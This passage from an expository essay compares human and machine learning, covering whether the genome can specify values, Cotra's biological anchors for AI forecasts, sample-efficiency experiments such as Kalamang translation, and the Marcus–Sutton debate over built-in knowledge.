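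Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome*, a 2022 LessWrong post. He concluded that the genome probably cannot directly specify values about learned concepts, and that it can only set up simple rewards and reflexes tied to the senses, a general way of learning, and the conditions in which people usually come to value similar things. Face-selective units in untrained networks pose the same problem, because their positions differ from one network to the next.

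One reply is that the genome could make people care about whatever activates a certain spot in the cortex, since brain regions are in similar places in most people. Sutskever considered this idea but rejected it because some children who lose half of their brain to surgery develop the usual regions in the remaining half. Patel added that areas normally used for vision take on other functions in blind people. These cases are evidence against each function having a fixed location, but location is far from arbitrary, since the face area is in its usual position even in people who have never seen.

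Byrnes has a more promising solution, which Marblestone explains with the example of a spider. When a child sees something small and dark dart towards them, an innate circuit detects it and makes them flinch. Another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance. It receives signals from the cortex about everything the child has learned to recognise, including spiders. Because the child's concept of a spider is often active just before a flinch, the predictor learns to respond to it. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" can frighten the child even though nothing has moved. The genome had to supply only the crude detector, the flinch and the means to learn the prediction.

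A similar mechanism could attach social feelings to learned ideas about friendship or status, if the older parts of the brain can detect simple social cues, such as eye contact or a tone of voice. But a general predictor alone would not explain why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers. That would require a predictor that favours some inputs or a crude innate response to snakes.

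This reply shows that an indirect route can be reliable, but it leaves much of Turner's claim intact, because the genome still does not specify the concept directly. In October 2022 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, that twin studies find many human values heritable. But reading skill is also highly heritable, even though people have to learn it, and genes could make people's values differ by influencing temperament, without storing the values themselves.

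The question matters for AI because developers may face the same difficulty. They can reward a system for what they can measure, but they do not know in advance how it will represent ideas such as honesty. Byrnes expects future brain-like systems to have explicit reward functions, and *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* describes the design of those functions as critical to making the systems safe. Patel sees some encouragement in human evolution, since people still seek status in a world where success looks nothing like it did when the desire evolved. Sutskever gives the less encouraging example of hunger, which worked well when food was scarce but guides people badly when it is plentiful.

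### Biological anchors for forecasting

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used similar comparisons to forecast when AI might transform the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a capable enough system, basing several of the estimates on biology, and then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

| Anchor | Assumption | Arithmetic operations |
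|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up | About 10²⁴ before adjustments |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes, but needs years of experience for each piece of feedback | About 10³³ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed | About 10⁴¹ |

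For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second and multiplied this by a billion seconds, about 30 years. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at any one time together performed an average of 10²⁵ operations per second and multiplied this by 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the other two 10% each. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates based on how neural networks improve with size. The median forecast was about 2050, but in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

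That year Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. It had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM could explain jokes but made mistakes that few adults would. Matching a childhood's computation was therefore not enough for adult competence with the methods of the time. This result alone cannot show whether PaLM needed a better learning rule, better data or something that people inherit.

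Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains, evolution and computers use computation so differently that we learn very little by matching the totals. The criticism is strongest for the evolution anchor. Most of the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems went into living their lives, and selection transferred hardly any of it to the genome. Rerunning it all might be enough to produce intelligence, but there is no reason to think it is necessary.

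### Learning a new skill from the same material

A fairer comparison gives a person and a machine the same new task, measures how much practice each needs, and states what each had already learned. Sutskever repeats LeCun's observation that teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours. But those teenagers have had about 16 years to learn how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so the ten hours measure how efficiently they build on that knowledge.

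Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people in a simple video game. Players who could recognise the game's ladders, keys and enemies finished in about two minutes. When the researchers changed the game so that nothing looked or behaved as expected, people took more than 20 minutes. The changes had much less effect on a reinforcement-learning program, which had no prior knowledge of such objects. The experiment shows that much of people's speed in a new game comes from what they already know, but it does not separate innate knowledge from learned knowledge.

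Machines can also learn quickly without such knowledge. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from scratch, playing each for the equivalent of two hours. In the median game, it scored 9% more than human testers who had practiced for about two hours. Its designers had built in a way of planning ahead, so it was not a blank slate either.

One of the best comparisons of people with language models used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) assembled a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and Tanzer used them to learn to translate the language. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, with the same material in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer had. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found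 that models benefited mostly from the translated sentences and little from the explanations of grammar. The model may therefore have learned in a different way from Tanzer, and both already knew a great deal about other languages.

This test measured in-context learning, which differs greatly from pretraining. Patel calculates that Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, has only about 0.07 bits of weight storage per training token. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of a prompt, about 35 million times as much. This compares storage space rather than useful information, but it helps explain why a model can follow the details of a chapter in its prompt yet have only a vague memory of one from training. Comparing a child's learning only with pretraining would leave out the way current models learn fastest.

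Sutskever thinks people would still have an advantage over machines after allowing for prior knowledge. Evolution could have prepared people for seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but hardly for mathematics or programming. If people learn these recent skills quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better learning method as well as better prior knowledge. This is plausible, but new skills can draw on old abilities. Readers use a part of the visual system that evolved before writing, and mathematics may draw on an innate sense of number and space. A convincing test would have to measure how much these older abilities help.

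### Should developers build more knowledge in?

Marcus argued in 2018 that AI needed more innate structure. His ten candidates included representations of objects, causality, sets and places, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. He pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had more built in than the company's earlier Atari program, which started with no rules, no special representation of any game and no method for searching through moves. Marcus suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaZero owed part of its success to the extra structure.

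Later work supported only part of this. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and also did very well at Atari games. It planned with a learned model of each game instead of the rules. DeepMind had removed built-in knowledge of particular games but kept a built-in search method, which is a general procedure for thinking ahead. Patel notes in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025) that MuZero was also limited by needing a separately trained network for each game.

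Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws the opposite lesson from the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which rely on human knowledge help at first but eventually do worse than general methods that can use more computation. Sutton counts language models among the methods that rely on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. In the interview with Patel, he also denies that pretraining provides a real prior, arguing that imitating text gives a model no goal by which to judge whether it is right.

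Patel replied that models which started with pretraining had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved a great deal since. Pretrained weights also make some behaviours more likely than others from the start, so they are a prior. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because it needs no experience of the physical world. That limits how far the example applies, but it does not show that pretraining is a poor starting point for learning from experience.

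Sutton also understates how old and widespread learning from others is, though trial and error may be more fundamental. He claims that animals have no basic process for learning by imitation, and that schooling is a recent human exception. But young zebra finches copy their tutors' songs, and monkeys learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys.

A stronger part of Sutton's case is that nobody can put everything into a system in advance, which he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, has to learn the habits of particular colleagues. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

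Experiments with images suggest that built-in knowledge helps more when a network has less training data. In the 1980s LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture. He reasoned that networks generalise better when they have more built-in knowledge of the task. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The convolutional networks did better after training on about a million pictures, but the transformers did as well or better after training on 300 million.

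Built-in knowledge is therefore most valuable when data are scarce, as they are for a baby, a robot learning in a real kitchen or a model of a language with few speakers. It also has to be the right knowledge. A well-chosen training objective helped a network learn from babies' head-camera videos, but three kinds of built-in help with grammar made no consistent difference to learning the disputed rules. Current language models can reason about objects or causes without having Marcus's ten items written in by hand, but they learn from far more data than a child receives, so their success does not show that a child could do without those items.

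Copying rewards from biology may work better than copying concepts. In their review *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), including Zador and Marblestone, discuss inferring the brain's cost functions from recordings and behaviour. Another proposal is to train AI systems on a series of challenges modelled on those our ancestors faced as they evolved. Mineault and colleagues hope such methods could reproduce people's capacity for cooperation without their prejudices, but describe many of the proposals as embryonic.

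Every child has to learn again what its parents learned, because their knowledge cannot pass through an egg or a sperm cell. Sutton points out that a digital system could learn something once and pass it to its successors as a starting point. Developers therefore have much less reason than evolution to limit what is inherited, since a machine can start with everything its predecessor learned.
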